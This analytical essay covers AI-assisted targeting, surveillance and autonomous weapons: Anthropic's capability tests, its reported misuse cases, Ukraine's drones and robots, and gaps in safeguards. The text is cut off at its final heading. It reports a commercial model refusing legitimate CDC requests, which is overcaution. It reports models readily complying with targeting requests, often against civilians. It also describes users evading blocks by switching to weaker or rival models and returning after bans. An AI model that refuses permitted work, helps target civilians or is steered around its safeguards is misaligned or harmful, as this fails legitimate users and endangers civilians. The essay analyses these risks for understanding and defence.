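Intelligence agencies employ targeters, who identify a person, vehicle or building of interest and locate it at a particular time. Anthropic argues that the cost of finding people often protects them from targeters more than secrecy does. Plenty of revealing data is free online or cheap to buy, but analysts who can search it are expensive. If AI did the searching, an agency could look for people it would not have paid analysts to find.

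In September 2026 the company published several tests of this work. In one, models read invented social media posts and worked out which accounts belonged to the same person. A typical set ran to 37,000 words, which would take an analyst about two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview finished its assessment in about 11 minutes. Reading 1,000 such sets would take an analyst more than a year of full-time work, whereas many copies of a model could work through them at once. Real posts are messier than invented ones, so Anthropic uses the accuracy scores to compare models, not to measure how well they would do in practice.

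Checking the model's mistakes would use up some of the time saved. If an agency used a model to screen 100,000 people and it wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, analysts would have to rule out 1,000 innocent people.

The most striking result came from a test in which models had to say where 6,000 photographs posted on the website Flickr were taken. Half of Mythos Preview's answers were within 37 km of the right place. For comparison, Anthropic used results from GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess a location from street-level images. The top 0.01 percent of players had a median error of 151 km.

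GeoGuessr players could look around the scene, while the models had only one picture, which should have favoured the players. But tourists photograph landmarks, which may be easier to place than an ordinary road. Anthropic got similar results with photographs newer than the models' training data, so memorisation probably does not explain the scores.

An error of 37 km is of little use for aiming a weapon, though it is impressive in a game. A circle with that radius covers about 4,300 square kilometres, more than two and a half times the area of Greater London. Mythos Preview placed 23.7 percent of the photographs within 1 km of their true location, which is close enough to send someone to search the area but not to pick out a building.

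The ranking of models also depends on the measure. The open-weight Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had almost identical median errors of about 385 km, but Kimi K3 placed 16.7 percent of the photographs within 1 km and Sonnet 5 only 9.9 percent. Kimi K3 would therefore pose a greater threat to someone in hiding.

Models differed much less when they worked from text. Anthropic gave them a week of real Twitter posts from each of 1,697 people and asked where each person lived. The median error was 20 km for Mythos Preview, 26 km for Kimi K3 and 31 km for Sonnet 5, so this ability is no longer limited to the strongest models. For 135 people (8 percent), at least one model's guess was within 1 km of home. Most of these people had mentioned a specific place, and Anthropic attributes 23 of the 135 results to luck.

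Knowing where someone lives is more useful to a secret police force than to an artillery unit, which needs to know where its target is now. Anthropic leaves that harder task to future research. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, came closer to testing it in *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), which describes asking several models to find people and targets in drone and satellite images. The models usually complied, and they often targeted civilians. A group willing to kill civilians might not mind this, but a force that wanted to hit only military targets would still need people to check the output, so it would save less labour than the models' rate of compliance suggests.

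### Hitting a vehicle in simulation

In the weapons tests, each model wrote software for a simulated drone and revised it between launches after seeing the results. The strike test had nine settings with 60 launches each. Other tests measured whether a drone could drop a payload within five metres of a target, roughly the lethal radius of a grenade, and whether it could reach a destination when satellite navigation failed or gave false positions.

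| Test | Claude Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike on a conspicuous parked vehicle | 80% | 70% | 15% |
| Strike on a vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 1.6% |
| Strike on a low-contrast vehicle | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| All nine strike settings | 20% | 13% | 1.6% |
| Payload near a stationary target | Nearly 100% | 92% | 83% |
| Payload near a moving target | 76% | 77% | 53% |
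| Payload near a weaving target in gusty wind | 28% | 4% | Almost none |
| Hardest navigation setting | No success | No success | No success |

A journalist could truthfully report either that Claude hits its target 80 percent of the time or that no model can reliably hit a vehicle that is camouflaged, evading or surrounded by decoys. Opus 5's overall hit rate of 20 percent, or 108 hits in 540 launches, depends on which settings the testers chose. The conspicuous parked vehicle alone accounted for 48 of the hits. The overall rate would be 12.5 percent without that setting and 26 percent with a second setting just as easy.

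These results are more worrying for civilians and unprepared police forces than for soldiers at the front. Attacking a delivery van outside a shop is much like the easiest setting. An army that expects drones hides its vehicles and keeps them moving, so attacking it is closer to the settings that no model solved.

The strike rates may understate how good the finished software was, because they count every launch, including the early ones. A model that missed with its first two launches and hit with the next ten would score 83 percent. The rates are also less precise than 60 launches would suggest, because each model made only five separate attempts at the software in each setting. One unusually good or bad attempt could move the result by as much as 20 percentage points.

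Kimi K3 looks almost useless in the strike test but fairly capable at dropping a payload on a stationary target. Its ability to drop payloads adds less than the score suggests, because Islamic State's human pilots were already dropping grenades from consumer drones in Iraq a decade ago.

The navigation results are the most reassuring for defenders. With a good satellite signal, every model in the table usually reached its destination. When the signal dropped out on the final approach, Opus 5 finished within five metres on about a third of its flights, while Kimi K3 ended up more than 100 metres away. Every model failed most of the time when it received false signals that drifted slowly. Jamming and false signals are common in the war in Ukraine, so a drone that can't cope with them would be of limited use there.

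### A real drone in an office

Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes an experiment that went beyond simulation. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI on practical work, wanted to know whether a model could make a drone find a particular person in an office and follow them. It split the job into five parts and ran 15 models on simulated versions of each. As a baseline, its staff wrote their own solutions with the help of AI coding agents.

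Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the staff's solutions on four of the five parts, but it could not complete the whole job on the real drone. It had mapped the office badly and the later steps depended on the map, so it flew the drone towards a wall that it had mistaken for a doorway.

The four out of five figure comes from the best of ten runs. On average, Fable 5 met the standard on only three parts, and Andon Labs found that models' consistent performance lags about six months behind their best performance. This inconsistency matters more in long jobs. If a model did each of five steps correctly 90 percent of the time, and the steps were independent, it would complete all five only 59 percent of the time.

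Anthropic regards the mapping as the only missing capability and expects a model that masters it to succeed at the whole job soon afterward. That seems plausible for an office, but the drone flew slowly in a single building, and Andon Labs didn't test it outdoors, in a crowd or against anyone trying to stop it.

The staff's own success may be the more important result. They were AI experts but not full-time roboticists, and with coding agents they got a real drone to do the whole job. This suggests that a person working with AI can already do things that AI can't do alone. The result doesn't show how much the AI helped, because no similar team tried the job without it.

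### Groups that Anthropic caught

Groups with real weapons projects have also used Claude. In the threat report it published alongside the tests, Anthropic described six weapons-related cases it had disrupted: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. It reported the tracking of American naval forces separately. In each of these cases, the company could see what people did with Claude but little of what they did elsewhere.

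| Case | How far the work got | What Anthropic observed | What is unknown or only claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons cell in northern Yemen | One test launch of a guided rocket, apparently a failure | Work on guidance software, and questions about the failure within hours | Whether two other missile projects got beyond software and plans |
| Russian freelancers | Software tested in simulation and loaded onto real circuit boards | A design for drones that choose human targets and attack without approval | Claimed funding from Russian state bodies, and whether a drone ever flew with the software |
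| China-based planning suite | Software that had gone through 12 versions | A default scenario with 12 targets in Taiwan | Whether the military used it, and whether its results were accurate |
| Iran-linked naval tracking | Handbooks compiled from public information | Recommendations for targeting US naval forces | Whether anyone used them in an attack |

The Yemeni cell came closest to a working weapon. It was developing a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a stated range goal of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic design. Anthropic found no evidence that the cell had fielded a weapon. Anthropic inferred that the rocket test had failed from the fact that the cell returned to Claude to find out what had gone wrong.

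Anthropic does not say who the cell worked for. Volz writes in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the context makes clear it was the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls northern Yemen. If so, the cell belonged to a group that already had experience with drones and missiles. *The Houthi Model* (2025), in Small Wars Journal, describes the group's technologically sophisticated attacks with several drones at once. The Houthis have also fired ballistic missiles at Israel, more than 1,500 km away, since 2023.

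The Houthis have lacked independence from Iran, which Western governments accuse of supplying many of their missiles and parts. According to *Looking West*, published by West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, finding funding and supplies that don't depend on Iran is a key objective for their leaders. AI could reduce their need for foreign engineers, but it can't provide rocket motors or explosives. It also speeds up only part of the work. The cell could ask AI for a diagnosis within hours of a failed launch, but it would have to build and fire another rocket to test that diagnosis.

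The Russian case caused alarm because the software's designers wanted a swarm of explosive drones that could pick out targets, including people, and attack them with no human decision. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, wrote for Axios that Anthropic had discovered "Russian drones designed to select human targets without human approval". Anthropic described software and circuit boards but did not report a swarm in flight. It judged that the designers were a small freelance team with links to a regional university, not part of the Russian state. The team used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work.

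Even so, a crude version of such a weapon may be easier to build than the word "autonomous" suggests. One of the hardest engineering problems is telling a soldier from a farmer, or a fighter from someone who is surrendering, and a group that doesn't care whom it kills doesn't have to solve it.

The China-based suite was designed to plan attacks on an opponent's radars and air defences, and it ranked targets by value and vulnerability. Partway through the project, its developer changed the default scenario to sites in Taiwan, including a command bunker, air bases and missile batteries. Anthropic believes that the developer was a defence researcher with links to the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences. The scenario does not by itself show that an attack is planned, because armed forces routinely model wars that they never fight. The accuracy of the rankings would also depend on data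 about Taiwan's defences, much of which is presumably secret.

China has plenty of engineers, so here AI saved time more than it supplied a missing skill. This is even clearer in another Chinese case, where Claude helped to write a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to stop torpedoes, then criticised each draft in the role of a hostile reviewer. Such work is useful to a defence manufacturer, but it is far from inventing a weapon.

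The Iran-linked operation gathered public information on American ships, aircraft and personnel in the region into handbooks. A commander can learn from these what to look for, but they are much less useful for finding a ship at a particular moment. A warship travelling at 20 knots covers 37 km in an hour and nearly 900 km in a day. To hit one, Iran would need a recent position from its own sensors or an ally's, and Anthropic doesn't report that the operation had such a position.

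### How much the help was worth

Basu concludes that very small groups can now do work that used to take "legions of spies, engineers or hackers". Anthropic's surveillance cases support this fairly well for spies. In one, a single operator in China did the work of a team of analysts, compiling files on religious leaders across Asia. In another, someone who spoke no Arabic used Claude to approach possible informants in Syria in the local dialect. A consultant in Mali used Claude for most of the engineering on a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. The system runs on other models inside the country, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant.

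These cases involve tasks that AI does well, such as reading, translating, writing reports and building ordinary software. The customers were usually states, which already had the data and the power to act on it. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* quotes the view that such states are "automating parts of the job" while choosing the same targets as before. An armed group without a state's data would probably gain less.

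The evidence on engineers is weaker. Akash Shah, in GNET's *AI Bypassing the Expertise Barrier* (2026), writes that no non-state armed group was previously known to have gone so far in replacing its engineers with commercial AI. Shah sees the Russian freelancers as a second example of AI making up for a lack of specialists.

"Replacing" seems about half right. The Yemeni cell ran several copies of Claude at once and divided work such as writing and checking code among them, as a manager would among staff. But Anthropic says the people in its weapons development cases already had expertise with their hardware, so AI added programming help to teams that knew a good deal about weapons. Shah also writes that the cell used AI to improve the precision and range of ballistic missiles. That was the aim, but it isn't yet known whether either improved, because the only reported test was of a different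 weapon and apparently failed. The two cases also come from one company's selection of its most notable misuse, so they are weak evidence of a pattern.

Shah's argument would still hold if these groups needed programmers most. The cell evidently found Claude useful, since it kept returning even though safeguards blocked many of its requests. It had also built simulation tools that work without Claude, so banning its accounts may have slowed the programme without ending it.

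The only source for all of this is the company that sells the model. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story, noted that when Anthropic published the cases, it was planning to offer its shares to the public. Reports that enemies want its product are also a kind of advertising for the company. Anthropic competes with the maker of Kimi K3, and it used the test results to argue that democracies should protect their lead in AI chips. Specialists also doubted its 2025 account of a Chinese hacking campaign, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*.

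On the other hand, some of what Anthropic disclosed is embarrassing to the company. Its safeguards let through part of the work on a missile programme, and people used Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. A company that was only trying to impress investors might have left out the failed rocket test or described it as a success. This makes the basic account of who used Claude and for what fairly credible. Anthropic's judgements about how much Claude helped deserve more caution, because it saw the conversations but not the physical work.

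Outside experts have done little to fill this gap. Volz quotes two who read the threat report before its release, but they discuss only its biological research cases. Shah relies on Anthropic's account. It is uncomfortable that the public has to learn about a missile programme from the company that supplied its software. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that AI companies are in an uncomfortable position when they have to decide what is safe "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight".

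The laboratory tests can also be read in two ways. They took place in simulation and never compared people who had AI with people who didn't. Ukrainian drones can already steer themselves to a target that an operator has chosen, so a sceptic can argue that the models were mostly reproducing what engineers had already done. Someone more worried can reply that the models did it alone in only a dozen or so launches, and that a real team would have all the help it could find.

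The worried reading is more convincing for a small group with some technical skill, at least for easy targets. Such a group doesn't need to invent anything and can correct the model's mistakes, as the staff at Andon Labs did. The sceptical reading fits an army better, because an army already employs people who can write this software, and its enemies hide, move and jam signals. Under either reading, both the group and the army still need materials and factories.

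### Trials with people, and evidence from wreckage

An uplift study with real drones would answer the main question of how much AI helps, and it need not involve weapons. Teams could compete to deliver a medical parcel to a marked spot on a windy day, some with a frontier model, some with an open-weight model and some with only the internet. If 20 percent of the teams without AI succeeded and 50 percent of those with it did, researchers would need about 40 teams in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Half of the teams should be beginners and half experienced engineers, since AI may help one much more than the other. The researchers should also record how long each team took, because AI might only make experienced teams faster.

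Anthropic could make its existing tests more informative, without flying anything, by publishing results for the last few launches separately. This would show how good the finished software was. Independent testers could also test other companies' models under the same settings, so the public would not have to rely on one developer's comparison of its own products with a rival's.

To check the misuse cases, Anthropic could let missile engineers with security clearances read the Yemeni cell's conversations and judge which problems Claude solved and how long the cell would have taken to solve them without it. Investigators could then look for matching physical evidence. UN experts have spent years examining the remains of Houthi missiles and drones, and a recovered flight computer might still hold some of its software.

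The cell's own progress would also help show what had held it back. If it soon flies a guided rocket that works, and the wreckage contains few foreign parts, it had probably been short of programmers. If its rockets are still failing a year from now, it was probably short of something that AI could not provide.

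## Building and fielding an autonomous force

Ukraine has much of what the Yemeni cell lacked, including an arms industry, foreign money and engineers who see their machines in combat every day. It is also short of soldiers, which gives it a strong reason to use machines in their place. Machines now carry most of the supplies to some positions, and drones can fly much of the way to their destinations by themselves. People still build, charge, launch and repair the machines, and usually pick the targets. Most of the figures on their use come from the Ukrainian government, its army or companies that sell the machines, all of which benefit from looking advanced.

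### How much of a flight is automatic

According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, software has taken over parts of a drone pilot's job, including navigation, tracking a target and analysing video, but it typically doesn't find, select and attack targets on its own. In 2025 the Institute for the Study of War likewise found that drones generally still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying the target.

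The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026), published on 6 November, describes groups of cargo drones that fly most of their route on their own, with an operator taking manual control only in the final minutes. The ministry credits the system with doubling one battalion's deliveries within a month. It doesn't give the number of deliveries before or after, or say whether the battalion also received more drones.

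Those final minutes limit how many drones one person can handle. If a flight takes 30 minutes and needs a pilot for the last three, one person could in theory handle ten drones that arrive at even intervals. If all ten arrive together, the pilot can guide only one. In August 2026, *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reported that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit, had one operator running five bomber drones.

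Fink and Westlake (2026) write in *NATO Drones* that software from the company Swarmer has supported more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine since April 2024. This figure needs care because they help to develop such systems, and "supported" could cover anything from coordinating a whole group to planning one drone's route. In the operations they describe, a person still confirms the target and decides whether to attack. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) criticizes the routine use of "swarm" for any large Russian drone attack. Drones in a true swarm exchange information and divide up the work, so a hundred drones flying separate preset routes are not a swarm.

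Reducing the number of pilots also saves less labour than it seems to. Suppose each drone needs one pilot and three other people to prepare, launch and maintain it. Five drones would need 20 people. If one pilot could fly all five, the unit would still need 16 people, only 20 percent fewer.

### Whether a machine has chosen to kill someone

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation into the attack. Ukrainian officers, drone experts and people who had examined the wreckage told the newspaper that operators had sent the drone to the station, but that AI chose the target during the last part of the flight. The drone missed the target. *Fully autonomous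 Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop.

If this account is right, the drone was an autonomous weapon, because nobody approved its final target. But people had chosen the petrol station, and the drone was aiming at an object there, not at the three people it killed.

A Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, says that in a test in about mid-2024, ten drones cut their communications near the town of Chasiv Yar, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers with no human decision. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test and officially does not field such weapons. According to AI Directory, which summarises a New Scientist report, the team inferred the deaths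 after human-piloted drones found "a couple" of bodies in the area. The town was heavily contested, so something else could have killed them. There is similar uncertainty about a UN panel's 2021 suggestion that drones in Libya might have attacked retreating fighters without an operator.

There is no confirmed case of a machine choosing on its own to kill a particular person. This is fairly weak evidence that it has never happened because, as Small Wars Journal points out, a drone that works without a link to an operator may leave no video or operator's log for investigators to check.

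People who build these weapons disagree about how close fully autonomous versions are. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* concludes from more than a dozen interviews that nobody has a complete weapon that navigates and then finds, selects and strikes targets by itself. Yet one interviewee, a drone developer for Ukraine's National Guard, said that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely. They may differ over what counts as having such a weapon. Engineers can assemble the parts into a drone that sometimes works, but an army needs thousands that work nearly every time.

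### Ground robots as porters and attackers

Ground robots have replaced people most clearly in transport. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) gives the Ukrainian defence ministry's count of supply and evacuation missions, which rose from 7,511 in January 2026 to 25,143 in August. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Robotic Army Is Growing Fast* reports a later total of more than 203,000 for the year. Robots would have had to average about 29,000 missions a month through the autumn to reach that total by early December.

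Individual units report the same trend. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that the 3rd Assault Brigade's monthly deliveries by robot grew from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons a year later. In another regiment, ground robots handle up to 90 percent of deliveries. But roughly 95 percent of the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot tasks are supply or evacuation, and only 2 percent are combat. Bidochko concludes that the robots mainly take over labour and do little to make the army more lethal.

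Attacks without infantry are rarer and get much more publicity, and several have been called milestones. Bidochko dates Ukraine's first fully robotic operation to late 2024. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine fields army of robots as Russia falls back on horses* credits a different unit with the world's first unmanned assault, in July 2025. In April 2026 President Zelenskyy announced that drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry or Ukrainian casualties, and that its defenders had surrendered. 404 Media found it unclear which mission he meant.

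"Unmanned" also does not mean "autonomous", as The Decoder pointed out in its report on the announcement. In the 2024 operation, soldiers were still fighting, but they steered the ground robots by remote control from beyond the range of the enemy's rifles.

Results in 2026 were mixed. In July, according to Bidochko, an uncrewed boat put a robot with a machine gun ashore on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, where the robot engaged targets. In the autumn, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots without any soldiers to attack Russian lines, and Russian drones defeated them. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, thinks the defeat won't matter much because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. But if Russia can stop each robot with a much cheaper drone, larger attacks would exhaust Ukraine first.

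### Holding ground among people

Taking a position is only part of an infantry soldier's job. *‘We don’t have infantry’* (Livingstone, 2026) reported in February that machines increasingly held Ukraine's front line, while the Lowy Institute argues that robots are not replacing infantry because soldiers still have to clear trenches, hold ground and search buildings. The disagreement is partly about what "hold" means. Drones can keep the enemy out of a field by watching it and attacking anyone who crosses, without a soldier in the trench, but they can't check a cellar, search a house for weapons or take over a town hall.

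That difference is crucial for a coup or an occupation. Many civilians have left the most dangerous parts of Ukraine's front, so an operator there can often assume that a moving figure is a soldier. In a capital city almost everyone is a civilian, and a new ruler wants most of them alive and at work. Success at the front is therefore weak evidence that machines could police an inhabited town without human help, and no public report describes them doing so.

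### Power, repair and factories

Robots still need people at their bases to charge or change batteries, load cargo and fix what breaks. UNITED24 Media reports that the unit behind one robot-only attack, near Kupiansk, was formed as a battalion in September 2025 and became a regiment in April 2026. The unit seems to have added people as it used more machines, though its people probably worked further from danger.

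Heavy losses increase this dependence. Mines, drones, gunfire, rough ground and broken communications often destroy robots. In one rescue described by Bidochko, Russian forces destroyed six robots sent for a trapped soldier before a seventh brought him out after 33 days. Ukraine judged the losses well worth it, but the rescue still required people to build seven robots.

At August's rate of 25,143 missions a month, the number of replacements would depend heavily on how many robots fail to return.

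| Share of missions that lose the robot (illustrative) | Robots to replace each month |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 250 |
| 5% | About 1,260 |
| 10% | About 2,510 |

An army that could not replace its robots at this rate would have to put soldiers back on the supply routes within months. Factories also need parts from other countries. The Insider cites a Ukrainian estimate that about 60 percent of the foreign components found in Russian weapons arrive through China. AI can help a manager find another supplier or improve a design, but it can't make the parts without machinery, materials and, so far, workers. There is no public evidence of a factory that makes and repairs a military force's machines without people.

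Better software could make drones more expensive to lose. Developers told Euromaidan Press that a smarter drone needs more computing power, which adds weight and cost and leaves less room for everything else. Neither army wants to put a costly computer into a drone it expects to lose on its first mission.

A remote-controlled robot may be useless if jamming cuts its link to the operator. An autonomous robot can carry on without the link, but nobody can then call it back if a family walks into its path.

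Commanders still decide where to attack and what risks to accept. In the system Fink and Westlake describe, software helps with a small part of command, working out which drone is best placed to continue a mission. Forethought fears losing the check that soldiers provide when they can refuse an illegal order. An army organised this way has fewer riflemen who could refuse, but its pilots and mechanics still could.

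### Humanoid robots

Robots with legs and hands matter mainly because stairs, doors and vehicles are built for people. If they worked, they could do some of the building searches that wheeled robots can't, but they are a long way from being able to do this.

The American start-up Foundation sent two of its Phantom MK-1 humanoids to Ukraine in February 2026. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots* reports that the robots mostly did supply work in dangerous areas. According to Ukrinform's *US start-up plans to send new humanoid military robots to Ukraine*, each could carry only about 20 kg and lacked the waterproofing and battery life for wide use. humanoid.guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles*, which summarises a BBC report, adds that the MK-1 could not get up after a fall.

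Foundation has since presented a successor, the MK2. In late November, InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) reported the company's claims that the robot can carry 91 kg and resist rain and dust, and that early production should begin in early 2027. The same article relays a report that Foundation ran short of cash in late October and paid its staff late. Foundation has a $24 million Pentagon contract, which Tangermann's *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (2026) describes as being for humanoid robot soldiers. Foundation's defence work so far concentrates on supply, and the company says a human should make the final decision to use force, though it has not ruled out armed versions if the US military asks for them.

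Wheeled and tracked supply robots are at level 9 on the Technology Readiness scale because an army uses them every day. The MK-1 is perhaps at level 6, a prototype tested in realistic conditions. An armed humanoid that could clear a building would be lower.

### American and Chinese programmes

The United States and China have far more money than Ukraine but less evidence from recent combat. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Press reports put the number delivered by the deadline in the hundreds. Two prototype uncrewed fighter jets, meant to fly alongside crewed ones, first flew in August and October 2025. According to Small Wars Journal, the jet programme gives machines more of the sensing and coordination while people keep the final decision to use force.

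US policy does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to Small Wars Journal, the policy leaves some doubt about what counts as appropriate, especially under heavy jamming. A commander could therefore move closer to full autonomy without a public change in the rules.

China displayed uncrewed aircraft and ground robots at a military parade in September 2025. In January 2026 its state television reported that one soldier could control more than 200 drones. That is 40 times the figure for Lasar's Group, but in a demonstration no enemy jams the signal or shoots at the drones. Outsiders have no good way to check how the Chinese drones would perform in a war.

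### What a secret attack took

The best public benchmark for a covert drone operation is the Ukrainian security service's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025. Zelenskyy said the operation used 117 drones, each with its own operator, and took a year, six months and nine days to prepare. He also said people who helped prepare it left Russia before the attack. The total number of people involved is not public. Ukraine claimed hits on 41 aircraft, while American officials told Reuters that drones hit up to 20 and destroyed about 10.

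AI could probably have done some of this work, such as reading reports and comparing satellite images. If each pilot had controlled five drones, as in Lasar's Group, 24 pilots could have replaced the 117, provided the drones did not all need attention at once. But AI could not have moved equipment, met people in person or supplied a state's money and weapons. If the physical preparation took up most of the 18 months, faster planning would have saved little time.

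A smaller team would also have been easier to keep quiet. Suppose 300 people had known about the operation and each had a 0.5 percent chance of giving it away, independently of the others. The chance of keeping the secret would have been

0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 22 percent.

With 93 fewer pilots, the risk of a leak would have risen to about 35 percent. Both the 300 and the 0.5 percent are invented, and pilots told at the last minute would have added less risk than planners who had known for a year. Even so, using fewer pilots would have reduced the risk without eliminating it.

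The attack also had a much more limited aim than a coup. It damaged aircraft in one day and took no territory. A force meant to seize and run a country would need far more machines, along with places to store, test and repair them, all of which would be very hard to hide for long. Plotters who already controlled a government could buy the machines openly through the ordinary defence budget and would need to hide only their purpose.

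### The dispute over reliability

On 26 February 2026, during its contract dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic explained why it would not supply AI for fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), the company's chief executive wrote that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power such weapons. He also argued that these weapons cannot be relied on to exercise the judgement that professional troops show, and that they need guardrails that do not yet exist. But he called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and thought that fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defence.

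People who need the weapons now make the contrary case. For an outnumbered army, an unreliable machine may be better than no defence. Ukrainian pilots lose drones to jamming, and a Russian unit called Rubicon hunts the pilots. In a 2025 interview with RBC-Ukraine, Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, called autonomy "the next stage of warfare", although he accepted that fully autonomous drones might be years away. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, predicted that by 2027 humans would be partly or fully out of the decision to attack, according to Euromaidan Press.

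Some makers expect reliable AI soon. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, told Euromaidan Press that its model identified Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty and that the next version would match the best pilots. That figure is the model's own estimate, not a measured success rate. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces told the same reporters that in battlefield tests AI regularly missed targets, including tanks, that human pilots could see.

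The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of models. Amodei's statement is about frontier models, which are far too large to fit in a small drone, while the drones in Ukraine carry much smaller models trained for one task. In Anthropic's simulations in September, newer frontier models still failed to write software that reliably hit vehicles in difficult conditions. That result is consistent with Amodei's view, but it tests a different use of the models.

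An officer in a trench and a company worried about civilians could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same test results because they have different places in mind. Suppose software correctly flags 80 percent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5 percent of civilian ones. Near the front, where perhaps 95 of every 100 vehicles are military, it would flag 76 military vehicles and an average of 0.25 civilian ones. In a city where only 5 of every 100 are military, it would flag four military vehicles and nearly five civilian ones, so more than half of its targets would be civilian.

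Both have a stake in the argument, since Anthropic was defending limits in its contracts and drone makers want to sell drones. On present evidence, Amodei seems right about weapons that would operate among civilians. The case for limited autonomy is much stronger on a battlefield that civilians have left, where jamming would otherwise cut off the pilot's control in the drone's last few seconds of flight.

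### Which parts exist

| What a force needs | What machines did in 2026 | What people still did | Status without people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Carried supplies and the wounded, and flew parts of routes alone | Loaded, launched and steered | In trial |
| Attack | Carried out raids without infantry, and in one reported case chose the final target | Steered most machines, usually approved targets | In trial |
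| Communications | Continued some flights after losing contact | Ran the networks, dealt with jamming | In trial |
| Command | Divided tasks among drones | Set aims, accepted risks, gave orders | Absent |
| Power and maintenance | Performed no publicly reported field work alone | Charged and repaired machines | Absent |
| Manufacture | Helped with design and production | Ran factories, found parts | Absent |
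| Holding ground among people | Watched and attacked from a distance | Searched buildings, dealt with residents | Absent |

Large numbers of remote-controlled machines already replace soldiers in the most dangerous jobs, but no existing force could keep operating for a month without its people. Such a force would need everything listed in the table at once, because even a perfect robot soldier would be useless without a way to recharge its battery.

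### Signs that would change this

The best measure of automation would be the number of people a unit needs per machine, including those who repair and recharge it. If a regiment tripled its missions while its staff fell by half, automation would have reached the support work behind the front. A rise in missions alone wouldn't be evidence of this, because the regiment could have achieved it by adding technicians.

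When ground robots attack, it will be worth watching whether they can hold the position afterwards. If they took a village and then guarded, supplied and repaired themselves there for several weeks without soldiers, that would be a far greater achievement than any robot assault so far. A modest early test for humanoids would be to work outdoors in the rain for a week without a technician.

The earliest signs may appear in factories. Companies would buy robots that repair other robots, and output would rise while employment fell. Analysts could see some of this in company accounts and trade figures years before a force was ready.

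An army that trusted its autonomous weapons to choose targets would also have reason to publish how often they chose wrongly and to let outside investigators check the figures. If it stopped requiring human approval without publishing those figures, that would suggest it had changed the rules more because of pressure at the front than because the weapons had become more reliable.

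## Who can use the most capable systems

Most people use AI on terms that a company sets, but Ukraine's army can decide for itself whether its drones need human approval to attack. The public can use frontier models with safeguards, or somewhat weaker open-weight models whose use nobody supervises. Governments negotiate their own terms, and developers can use their strongest models before anyone else.

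### Safeguards on public models

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. They also run classifiers that block requests and answers that look harmful. Staff look for signs of misuse across many conversations and ban the accounts responsible. If a model seems too dangerous even with these protections, the developer can release it only to selected users.

Harmful projects are hard to spot when they consist of ordinary requests. One of the operations that Anthropic disrupted bought goods for Russian government and defence customers, and its individual requests for prices or lists of suppliers looked mundane. Stricter blocking would catch more such projects but also obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to arrange suitable access for the agency.

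None of the weapons and cyber cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved its Fable or Mythos models. The stronger safeguards on those models may have worked, but people also had little time to misuse them. Anthropic made the first Fable model generally available only in June, less than three months before the cases end in August. Weaker Claude models were useful enough for Russian spies and a Yemeni missile project, so restricting the best models does not prevent the harm that older ones can do.

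In one biological case, safeguards reduced the help a user got but didn't end it. Classifiers on stronger models blocked high-risk research, so a researcher working on a dangerous virus spent weeks using two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help. This protection may not last, because a developer's weakest model tends to improve with each generation.

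Bans have a mixed record too. Anthropic banned an operator who was supplying Claude to researchers in countries where the company doesn't offer it, but the operator was back within days. The operator also used another developer's model for requests that Claude would refuse. One company's refusals achieve little if a rival's model is about as capable and has looser rules.

The effect of a ban depends on how quickly the developer finds the banned operator's next account. If the operator always needed five days to return and the developer took four weeks to notice, the operator would have access about 85 percent of the time. If the developer noticed in two days, access would fall to 29 percent of the time.

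### Project Glasswing

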